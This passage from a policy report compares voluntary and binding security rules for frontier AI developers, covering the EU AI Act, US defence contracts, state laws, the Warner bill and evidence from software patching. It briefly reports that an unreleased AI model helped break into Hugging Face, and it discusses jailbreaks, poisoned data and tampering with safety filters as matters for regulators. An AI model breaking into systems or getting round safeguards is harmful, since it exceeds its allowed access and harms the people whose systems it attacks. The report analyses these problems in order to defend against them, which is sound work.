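The EU may not be able to punish anyone for these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's "development". I find the Article 55 argument stronger for a model that the developer later sells, because a duty to secure it from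 the start would mean little if it didn't apply during testing, and weaker for a model that never reaches the EU market.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. The UK AISI has far more technical staff, though it has no enforcement powers. The Office can get help from a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

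### What the regulator tells the developer

Most of the information goes from the developer to the AI Office. A signatory sends its general safety framework and then a report on each new model, covering its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. With some exceptions, it must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

The Office normally gets the model report by the day of release. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. It may therefore not see the details until three weeks after customers start using the model.

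According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before release. But it needs a reason to investigate, and the Code does not give the AI Office a routine testing period like the one in Executive Order 14409. The exclusion for research and testing might also give a developer grounds to resist an evaluation before release. CAISI and the UK AISI probably see more unreleased models through voluntary agreements than the AI Office does under a binding law.

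The Act doesn't give the AI Office a general duty to share what it finds. The Office must send a developer its preliminary findings before fining it, and an order to fix a weakness must describe the problem well enough for the developer to act. But a developer that isn't under investigation could remain unaware of a weakness the Office found in its model or a rival's.

When signatories to the Code identify risks, they must take account of any relevant information the Office sends them, but the Office doesn't have to send any. Section 704 would require the NSA to share guidance but let developers ignore it. A law that required the agency to share guidance and developers to take account of it would work better than either duty alone.

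The Code extends this rule to information from other bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose, and gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. If the Office endorsed the network, the Code could require signatories to consider a warning that began as voluntary British or American advice.

Secrecy would limit the AI Office's role. It isn't an intelligence agency, so it has less to offer than the NSA on foreign weapons or hacking programmes. The Code allows developers to remove information from their model reports if national security law requires it. If the NSA gave OpenAI classified advice about a weakness, OpenAI might have to withhold that advice from the European regulator that checks its security.

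### Industry objections

Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty has some merit. A developer must decide whether risks are "acceptable" and safeguards "appropriate", and the AI Office may later disagree. There is much less uncertainty about protecting weights, where the Code lists specific measures. A detailed list of safeguards against jailbreaks would go out of date quickly, so a lasting rule on them has to be somewhat vague. The drafters proposed reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, which seems slow for a field where new attacks appear every month.

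Companies also object to the cost. Outside evaluations, secure hardware and detailed reports are expensive, but the developers of the most capable models can generally afford them, and the Code allows smaller companies to send less detailed reports. Much of the work may not be new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the Code's measures with existing industry practices. A company that already follows a measure mainly pays to prove that it does, so the Code may change less than a reader would expect from its length, at least among the companies that signed.

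Delay is a more serious concern for companies that release a new model every few months. Twenty business days is four weeks, or almost a third of a 90-day gap between models. But outside evaluators can work while the developer finishes its own tests, and the developer can skip the outside evaluation for a model no more dangerous than its predecessor. The delay therefore mostly affects models with new dangerous abilities, which are most worth delaying.

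Some safety groups have the opposite complaint, that the rules are too easy to satisfy on paper. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. With 36 evaluation staff, the AI Office can't check everything. It could start by asking outside evaluators what access and how much time the developer gave them, and comparing their answers with the developer's report. The Code already lets evaluators send this information directly to the Office.

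## Binding security rules in the United States: defence contracts and state laws

The United States has no federal law like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but developers that sell to the Defense Department or fall under the laws of California, New York or Illinois can still face binding security duties. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require developers to let the NSA test new models.

### The security framework for defence suppliers

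Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the department buys. The Secretary must then require suppliers to follow it, by amending the department's contract rules or through "other similar action". The requirement covers any company with a Defense Department contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. It extends to the components behind the product, including the model weights, source code, training data and evaluation software.

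Developers often sell the department much the same model that they sell to everyone else, so protecting the weights to meet its requirements would also protect them for other customers. In *CMMC For AI?*, Ferraro (2026) expects the contract rules to influence security standards well beyond defence.

However, the definition covers only systems that the department has acquired. A foreign intelligence service may most want to steal a developer's next model, which is still in training. That model would fall outside the rules until the department bought it, except where it shared code or data with a model already sold. A developer that supplies the department only through a cloud company might also fall outside the rules, because the law covers companies that contract directly with the department. The department could close that gap by requiring contractors to pass the duty on to their suppliers.

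The framework must address dishonest or careless insiders, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It must also cover controls such as staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section doesn't mention jailbreaks or foreign misuse of a model, so a supplier could probably comply fully and still have weak safeguards against misuse.

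The most capable systems get priority, and the strictest tier for them must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government systems used for intelligence, military command and classified work. This is the closest American law comes to prescribing a level of security for model weights. Meeting this requirement would probably mean defending against foreign states, which Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not claim to do.

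The department has a lot of room to soften these requirements. It must weigh the benefits of each one against how much it would slow AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favour speed, because Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo in January included the line "speed wins".

Congress also set no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, which the department did not have to publish. A related review under section 1512, on how the department secures its own AI, was due on 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Between those dates, the department suspended the main part of the certification scheme that Congress had told it to build the framework on.

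### How the Pentagon checks its suppliers

The scheme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels, according to SecurityWeek. Level 1 protects basic information about federal contracts. Level 2 protects sensitive but unclassified information, using a NIST standard with 110 controls. Level 3 protects the most critical of that information against skilled, persistent attackers such as foreign states.

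Most of these security duties predate CMMC. Defence contracts already required suppliers to protect such information, but the department mostly relied on suppliers' own word that they complied. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes companies that accepted the earlier clauses without doing the work needed to comply. CMMC was supposed to solve this by using outside assessors. The Cyber AB, which accredits those assessors, argues that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry, but it has a stake in this argument because most of its role depends on the department requiring outside assessment.

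A survey of 302 contractors suggests how unreliable their own scores may be. Merrill Research conducted it in May 2026 for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to contractors, so CyberSheath benefits from the worry the results create. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports these figures:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score, out of 110 | 33 | 51 |
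| Contractors very or extremely confident that their score was accurate | 89% | 65% |

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control. A company with the average score of 51 has lost 59 points, so it lacks at least 12 of the 110 controls. It would need 88 points even for a conditional Level 2 certificate.

The fall in confidence may partly reflect the threat of an audit. When Merrill Research ran its survey, outside assessments were six months away, and contractors may have started checking their scores more carefully. If so, the prospect of an audit was already making self-assessments more accurate. The survey measured contractors' confidence in their scores, so it can't show how wrong the scores were.

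The outside assessments were to begin on 10 November 2026 for new contracts at Level 2. On 13 July, the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended them and began a 60-day review. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Officials also cited a shortage of assessors. A companion memo directed contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026).

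Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) points out that suppliers must still protect the information, report cyber incidents and submit their own scores. The government also still assesses some suppliers itself. A supplier that knowingly submits a false score can be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. But such a lawsuit depends on someone discovering that the score is false, which was the assessors' job.

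Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defended the change by arguing that a certificate shows a company's security only at one point in time. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half favoured the pause. Davies is right about certificates, but a self-assessment has the same limit, and the person doing it has a reason to score generously. Continuous monitoring would be better than either if the department could see the results.

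In October, the task force set out several short- and medium-term steps for fixing the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The case for the pause is much weaker for AI developers than for the small manufacturers Davies was worried about, because only a few companies supply the most capable models and they can afford an audit. The department could keep outside assessments for these companies, and it already has to match security to the risk under section 1513.

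An ordinary CMMC assessment would not be enough to protect model weights, though. The NIST standard used for Level 2 protects government information on a contractor's systems. A developer could earn all 110 points on the network that handles its defence paperwork while its commercial model weights sat on other machines outside the assessment. To protect the weights, the department would have to include those machines in the assessment, which is the most useful thing the section 1513 framework could do.

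### A proposal for incident reports from suppliers

On 2 June 2026, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Among other things, the bill would require a reporting clause in every Defense Department contract for a frontier AI model. After enactment, new contracts would need the clause from day 30, and the department would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days.

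| What the supplier discovers | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or credible evidence of an attempt | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to get sensitive information, including through staff | 72 hours |
| A compromise in the supply chain | 72 hours |
| Poisoned data or tampering with safety filters | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability or backdoor | 7 days |
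| Seriously worrying behaviour or abilities that it had not already disclosed | 7 days |

The clause would apply to most incidents involving any of the supplier's models, including ones the department had never bought, which makes it broader than section 1513. If OpenAI had been under such a clause in July, it would probably have had seven days to report that an unreleased model had helped break into Hugging Face.

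The clause would also cover findings from government tests. If CAISI showed a supplier a serious way around its access controls, the supplier would have to tell the Defense Department within a week, and the department would have to pass the report to the AISC. The NSA would learn of weaknesses CAISI found without either agency having to arrange it.

The report must describe what the supplier has done to contain or fix the problem, but the clause doesn't require the supplier to do either. Still, a supplier would find it harder to tell a major customer that it had done nothing than to ignore a weakness privately. The department must also notify the armed services committees within seven days of a report, so Congress would see some of the findings that section 704 would let the NSA keep to itself.

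A supplier might search less thoroughly for weaknesses because each serious discovery would trigger a report to its customer and to Congress. The bill tries to limit this by requiring guidance that supports "good-faith compliance". Explicit protection from lawsuits over what a company reports would probably reassure suppliers more, but the bill does not include it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee the day Gillibrand introduced it. Its provisions would have a better chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Basumallik and colleagues found in July that both the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. Reporting within the department is a smaller step than reporting by its suppliers, because the company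 that built a model is the first to find many of its weaknesses.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering.

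The law doesn't specify how good that protection must be. A company could describe defences that would stop only amateurs and still comply. But it must follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promises to isolate its weights and then leaves them on an ordinary server has broken the law. The law therefore makes a voluntary promise binding, which may encourage companies to promise less.

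California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company might not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. Gillibrand's bill would require the company to report the same theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

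California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so the state depends largely on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of the state's own reporting rule, if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then failed to do so would violate California law. California could therefore enforce guidance that has no legal force of its own, such as advice from CAISI, but only on incident reporting.

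New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The reporting deadline is an improvement on California's 15 days, because an earlier warning is far more useful when other models share the weakness. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the developers, and that office may have more expertise than an attorney general's staff would.

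Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The rest of the law is similar to New York's and also takes effect at the start of 2027.

An audit can show that a company does what it says, which was the main thing missing from the scores for the White House commitments. It helps less if the company has committed to very little. If a developer's framework is weak, an auditor can confirm that the developer follows it, and the developer may be complying with the law, but its security is still weak.

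The states' approach lets a company update its framework as attacks change, whereas a fixed list of controls would have to wait for a legislature. But as a result, none of the three laws sets a minimum level of security for model weights, unlike the EU's code, which does so in some detail. The laws also don't require a developer to let the government test a model before release, or to fix what a tester finds.

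### Federal attempts to override state laws

Some developers and members of Congress want a single federal rule in place of the state ones. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the fiscal 2026 defence act but failed because neither party gave the idea enough support, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*.

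President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025. Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to identify burdensome ones and withdraw certain federal funding from states that have them. The order commits the administration to working with Congress on a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

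Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the fiscal 2027 defence bill could include another attempt to restrict state laws. Obernolte's CAISI bill would restrict states much less, because it covers only the information a company gives CAISI.

If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the binding American rules that apply to developers with no government customers. Defence contracts would not be affected. Companies reasonably complain that three reporting systems with different deadlines waste effort, but Congress could fix that by adopting the strictest of the three instead of removing them all.

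### Warner's bill for compulsory testing

Warner voted in May for the Senate Intelligence Committee bill that includes section 704. In July he introduced a much tougher version in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would work like this:

1. A new board at NIST, with members from government and industry, develops a process for deciding which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.
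2. At least 21 days before releasing a model with such capabilities, the developer gives the AISC access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it.
3. The developer registers the model with NIST before release.
4. The NSA Director shares guidance based on tests in the test-bed.

The fourth step is almost the same as in section 704, and a developer could still ignore the guidance. Larkfield, the imagined company from earlier, would have to hand over its coding model but could then release the model without the recommended filter.

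The bill drops section 704's requirement for the developer's consent, and with it the aim of using guidance to encourage participation. It also gives operators of critical infrastructure a way to test a new model's effect on their systems before the model is released. A water company, for example, could find out whether the model can break into its controllers in time to protect them.

The most worrying part of the bill for developers is the access to weights. If the NSA needs working copies, it could hold the weights of every leading American model in one place. That would be an extremely valuable target, and the bill doesn't specify how the agency should protect the weights or when it should delete them. Letting the NSA test most models on the developers' own machines would avoid much of the danger, though the agency might reasonably refuse if it wanted to use classified attacks.

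A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the daily minimum equals about two and a half minutes of sales. The bill sets no maximum, so a court might impose much more, but a company that valued an early launch might well risk the minimum.

The developer would first have seven days to avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access to it. A company that had published the model's weights could not withdraw it.

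The fine runs for each day the model is available without the developer "having obtained the voluntary security guidance", but section 704 sets no deadline for the NSA to write that guidance. A developer that gave access a week late might therefore keep paying until the agency finished, even if the delay was entirely the agency's fault. Congress could solve this by stopping the fine on the day the developer provides access. A deadline for the guidance would also help.

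The bill also improves on the committee's version in that all the agencies in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, rather than the NSA Director alone, would decide whether that process needs to change for AI weaknesses.

Executive Order 14409's statement that it authorises no compulsory licensing would not limit Warner's bill if it passed, because an act of Congress overrides an executive order. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed compulsory testing when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would make developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. A developer could not legally release its model until it had complied. Neither bill would require developers to fix the weaknesses that the tests reveal.

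## Evidence from ordinary cybersecurity: the same advice with and without legal force

No American law requires AI developers to fix weaknesses found in government tests, so there is no direct evidence of what such a requirement would achieve. Ordinary cybersecurity offers indirect evidence, because governments in the United States and the United Kingdom have issued much the same security advice with and without legal force, and researchers have counted how many organisations followed it.

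### The US list of exploited software flaws

In November 2021 CISA began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers have already used. Attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so the list helps organisations decide what to fix first. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the Binding Operational Directive that created the catalogue, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every listed flaw by a set date. The default was six months for flaws with an identification number from before 2021 and two weeks for newer ones. The list and its dates are public, and for everyone else they are advice.

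CISA lists a flaw only if it has an identification number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear remedy exists. Agencies can't get a waiver. If an agency can't install the fix in time, it must take the affected machine off the network.

Agencies also had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline. This is therefore a test of a legal duty backed by supervision, which is weaker than one backed by fines.

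### Repair rates at agencies and elsewhere

The most direct comparison comes from Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used Bitsight's 2023 scans of 1.4 million organisations' internet-facing systems. The scans could detect 195 of the listed flaws, and federal agencies fixed 63% more of these by CISA's deadline than other organisations did.

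The average gap in on-time rates was about 15 percentage points, consistent with roughly 39% for agencies and 24% for everyone else. The study's overall rate of 40% is higher because it gives more weight to flaws that turned up often. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, the rates were 53.6% for agencies and 34.2% for everyone else. Agencies did better, but they still missed a large share of their legal deadlines.

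Agencies had also fallen short under earlier directives, with an on-time rate of 52% in fiscal 2018 and 59% in fiscal 2019 against a target of 70%, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019).

CISA's own figures also favour the agencies. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had enrolled in CISA's scanning service. If agencies would have improved by 31% without the directive, then the directive removed a further 59% of their long delays:

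1 − (0.28 / 0.69) ≈ 59%

But CISA didn't publish the starting levels, so the volunteers could still have ended with a smaller share of flaws open that long. For example, if agencies began at 60% and the volunteers at 20%, the agencies would have ended at 17% and the volunteers at 14%.

Repair has since become slower overall. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports Verizon's figures for more than 13,000 organisations. These organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The figures don't separate agencies from companies. Much of the data came from the security company Qualys, which contributed more than a billion repair records over four years of Verizon reports (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

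The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to fix also rose, from 11 to 16. Multiplying each year's number by the share fixed gives about the same result:

- 2024: 11 × 0.38 ≈ 4.2
- 2025: 16 × 0.26 ≈ 4.2

This is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations were fixing as many flaws as before and that the list had grown beyond what they could handle. A legal deadline can make a flaw the top priority, but it doesn't add staff, so other repairs may have to wait.

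### Whether the directive caused the difference

Federal agencies are mostly large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster, so some of the 63% advantage may come from size. But government bodies as a whole were among the slower groups in the study, which Edwards attributes to state and local governments. The directive doesn't bind these governments, which resemble federal agencies more than companies do but usually have less money.

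A fairer test would compare how quickly agencies and companies fix serious flaws that are not on the list. If agencies were also much faster at fixing those, the difference would be due to their staff and systems, not the directive. Edwards doesn't report that comparison.

Listing a flaw probably helps organisations that have no duty to fix it. Across all organisations, half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone within about 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Some of this difference is due to severity, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with only 30% of the others. Among critical flaws, organisations still fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. News of attacks using a flaw may also have led organisations to fix it sooner, whether or not CISA had listed it.

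Organisations that follow the list voluntarily can improve a lot. CISA had set only voluntary goals for infrastructure operators, yet Cybersecurity Dive reported that their repair times for listed flaws fell over two years by 50% for critical flaws and 25% for high-severity ones. But the advice they followed was partly a product of the directive. CISA had to keep the list accurate because agencies were legally bound by it, and security companies then built the list into their products. A purely voluntary list might have been less useful.

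The directive probably did make agencies faster. Bitsight's comparison could be misleading because agencies are larger than most organisations, but size can't easily explain why their long delays fell so much more than the volunteers' did. The 63% figure is more likely to overstate than understate what the legal duty added.

### Shorter deadlines from 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), partly because attackers' use of AI may leave less time between a patch and an attack. Agencies must now ask four questions about each flaw:

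1. Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine?

If the answer to all four is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already exploited it. Lower-risk flaws can wait, which is sensible given limited staff. The law firm Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt them, so there are no results yet.

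The new rules also reach some companies, because FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules compulsory from the same date. For everyone else the directive is still advice, though CISA's acting director "strongly encourages" similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

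Many cloud companies serve both government and commercial customers, so researchers could make a much better comparison by looking at repair times for the two services within one company. If the company fixed both equally fast, that would also be a good sign for security rules in defence contracts.

### The UK code for connected products

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of internet-connected consumer products, such as televisions, cameras and toys. The government at first wanted the industry to regulate itself, but too few companies seemed to be following the code, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*.

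*The UK PSTI Act Comes Into Effect*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that many manufacturers told the government they would rather face regulation than compete on security. This makes sense if customers can't tell which product is more secure, because a company then gains little by spending more on security.

The resulting law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, took effect on 29 April 2024. It made a few basic parts of the code mandatory, including publishing a way for people to report security flaws. Anyone can check a manufacturer's website for this, and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of yearly checks since 2018.

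| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Stage of the UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code published |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced in November |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law in force from April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

On this measure, the law made no visible difference to the trend. From 2018 to 2022, the share grew by an average of 4.35 points a year. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to 40.2% in 2025, and the actual figure was 40.5%. The share fell in 2023 because the researchers greatly expanded their sample, which makes that year a poor starting point for judging whether the law caused the jump in 2024.

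That doesn't prove the UK law had no effect. The survey covered 491 manufacturers around the world in 2025, and the law applies only to products sold in the UK. The researchers added 68 manufacturers that year, only 16 of which had a reporting policy. Without them, the share with a policy would have been 43%. Some companies may also have acted before 2024 because they expected a law, in which case the earlier trend already includes part of its effect.

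A narrower measure gives better evidence that the law worked. The UK rules require manufacturers to tell people how to report a flaw and when to expect a response. The share of manufacturers that did both more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the UK law. Others are in the legal section of the company's website, which suggests that those companies were mainly trying to comply.

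### The shops and the business market

The Act also gives retailers duties, and Panesar and colleagues checked the makers of popular products at shops in three regions.

| Location of shops | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

British shops had the highest share of manufacturers with a policy in both years, and three chains reached 100%. But the share grew least in the UK, the only one of the three regions where this law applied. Part of the American increase probably comes from a change in method. The researchers checked 29 manufacturers at Walmart in 2024 but only the top 15 in 2025, and makers of bestsellers are more likely to have a policy.

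A British law can raise the American figure, because a manufacturer that sells the same camera in London and Chicago usually needs only one policy on one website. Manufacturers were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, and for similar Australian rules that began in March 2026.

Companies that make connected devices for businesses were much more likely to have a reporting policy, despite little legal pressure. In the survey's separate sample of these companies, 44 of 48 had one. The Act doesn't cover some business devices, and the government has proposed another code of practice for them, according to Wired-Gov. Business customers can ask about security before they buy, which may matter more than the law. But the sample is small and may contain mostly large, well-run companies.

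### Compliance on paper and enforcement

Companies that have a policy don't always deal with the reports they receive. Weber, which makes barbecues, appears to have adopted its policy because of legislation such as the UK Act. According to Panesar and colleagues, it responded to only 33% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the platform that handles them. For Peloton, the fitness company, the figure was 11%. Tefal's product manuals direct people to a reporting page that no longer loads.

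The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a company to comply, stop sales or recall a product, and it can prosecute. It has promised to publish any enforcement action, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations*.

There is little sign that OPSS has used these powers. From April 2025 to March 2026, it grouped its published actions under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected products. This is weak evidence, because an action over a connected product could appear under product safety or remain unpublished. If there was no enforcement, the manufacturers that added response times did so because of the duty itself, the threat of a penalty or pressure from shops.

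Better evidence may come from the government's interim review of the Act, which was collecting companies' views in August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). The review will lack a good official baseline. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* checked the websites of 70 businesses just before the law took effect, but the sample was not representative.

### What carries over to AI models

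Neither CISA's list nor the UK law shows whether a legal duty makes a company solve a hard technical problem. An agency that follows CISA's list installs a patch written by someone else, but an AI developer has to invent the fix. The UK law does bind manufacturers, but publishing an email address and a response time takes little work.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites an early study in which software makers released patches faster when researchers told them and the public about a flaw at the same time. It also notes that little data exists on how official orders to patch affect organisations. Using publicity to put similar pressure on an AI developer would be risky, because anyone could use a published jailbreak right away.

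CISA's rules for listing flaws also lead to better results in America than an AI equivalent would get. The catalogue leaves out flaws that have no remedy, so an agency never faces a deadline for something nobody knows how to fix. Many jailbreaks are closer to flaws with no remedy. Attackers have already exploited every listed flaw, which is a strong reason to act even without a legal duty. Findings from pre-deployment testing concern harm that hasn't happened yet, so developers would probably follow voluntary guidance about them less often than companies follow CISA's list.

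Repairs are also harder to check in AI models than in ordinary software. Bitsight can often tell from outside whether a company has installed a patch, but a fix to a model's behaviour may only make an attack less reliable. If retraining cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 2%, and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no successes and might declare it fixed, but an attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

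A legal deadline for fixing jailbreaks would therefore need to define "fixed", for example as a maximum success rate over a set number of attempts by an outside tester. The tester would also have to vary the attack. Otherwise a developer could technically comply by blocking one exact wording, much as a manufacturer can publish a reporting address and ignore the reports.

The evidence applies better to flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as those CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, because a developer can patch them in the usual way. Access controls on model weights are also fairly easy to inspect. Deadlines could work for both much as they do for federal agencies.

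CISA's approach to machines that an agency can't patch could also be useful for AI. A developer that couldn't fix a dangerous weakness in time would have to switch off the affected feature, or limit it to vetted customers, until an outside tester was satisfied. The developer then wouldn't need to prove a complete repair before the deadline. This approach would be expensive for the developer, though, and wouldn't work for open-weight models.

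Leading AI developers also have different reasons for delay. Many organisations are slow to patch because they have thousands of machines and too few staff. A developer that delays a safeguard against misuse is more likely to be worried that the safeguard would block honest customers. The federal repair figures can't show how well a legal duty would overcome that reluctance, because agencies don't lose paying customers when they install a patch.

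## How voluntary guidance and binding requirements compare

Patching records and product checks suggest that simple repairs get done somewhat more often when the law requires them. But the AI programmes differ in more than legal force, as the table shows. Section 704 and Warner's bill are still proposals.

| Case | Applies to | What triggers action | How specific it is | How fast it arrives | Who checks | What follows from inaction | What the public learns |
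|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 704 | Developers that lend a model | A test in the NSA's test-bed | The NSA decides | No deadline | Nobody | Nothing | Researchers' papers |
| NNSA's nuclear list | Anthropic | A year of secure testing | A list of warning signs | 16 months from first test to announced classifier | NNSA marked the test results | Nothing | Summary scores |
| CAISI and UK AISI tests | Developers with agreements | A successful attack | Working attacks, discussed with engineers | Often at once | The testers, sometimes | Nothing | Whatever the companies and agencies publish |
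| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that ask for a review | A secret score for hacking ability | Assessments, shared "as appropriate" | Review of up to 30 days | Nobody has a duty to | No penalty in the order | Very little |
| Guidance on AI agents | Any organisation | Publication | Mostly general | No schedule | Nobody | Nothing | The full text |
| 2023 White House commitments | 16 companies | A public promise | Vague | At signing | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Companies' own disclosures |
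| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Systemic risk | Detailed on weights, loose on misuse | Rules known in advance | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | At most a summary |
| Defence contracts (section 1513) | Companies that contract with the department | A purchase | No public framework yet | No deadline | The department | Possible loss of the contract | Little |
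| State laws | Large frontier developers | A new framework or an incident | Developers write their own rules | Rules known in advance | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines | Developers' frameworks |
| Warner's bill | Developers of models with dangerous abilities | A planned release | The NSA decides | No deadline for advice | Nobody checks fixes | Fines for withholding a model, none for ignoring advice | A register of models |
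| CISA's list | Federal agencies; advice for others | Evidence of attacks | Names the flaw and the remedy | With a deadline, as short as three days | CISA | Supervision, no set penalty | The list and its deadlines |
| UK product law | Makers of connected products sold in the UK | A sale | A few exact rules | Rules known in advance | OPSS | Orders, recalls or prosecution | Makers' reporting policies |

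Among the AI cases, the most specific advice reaches the fewest developers, because testers have to examine a particular model to identify its flaws. CISA's list is both specific and widely used, but only because thousands of organisations run the same software.

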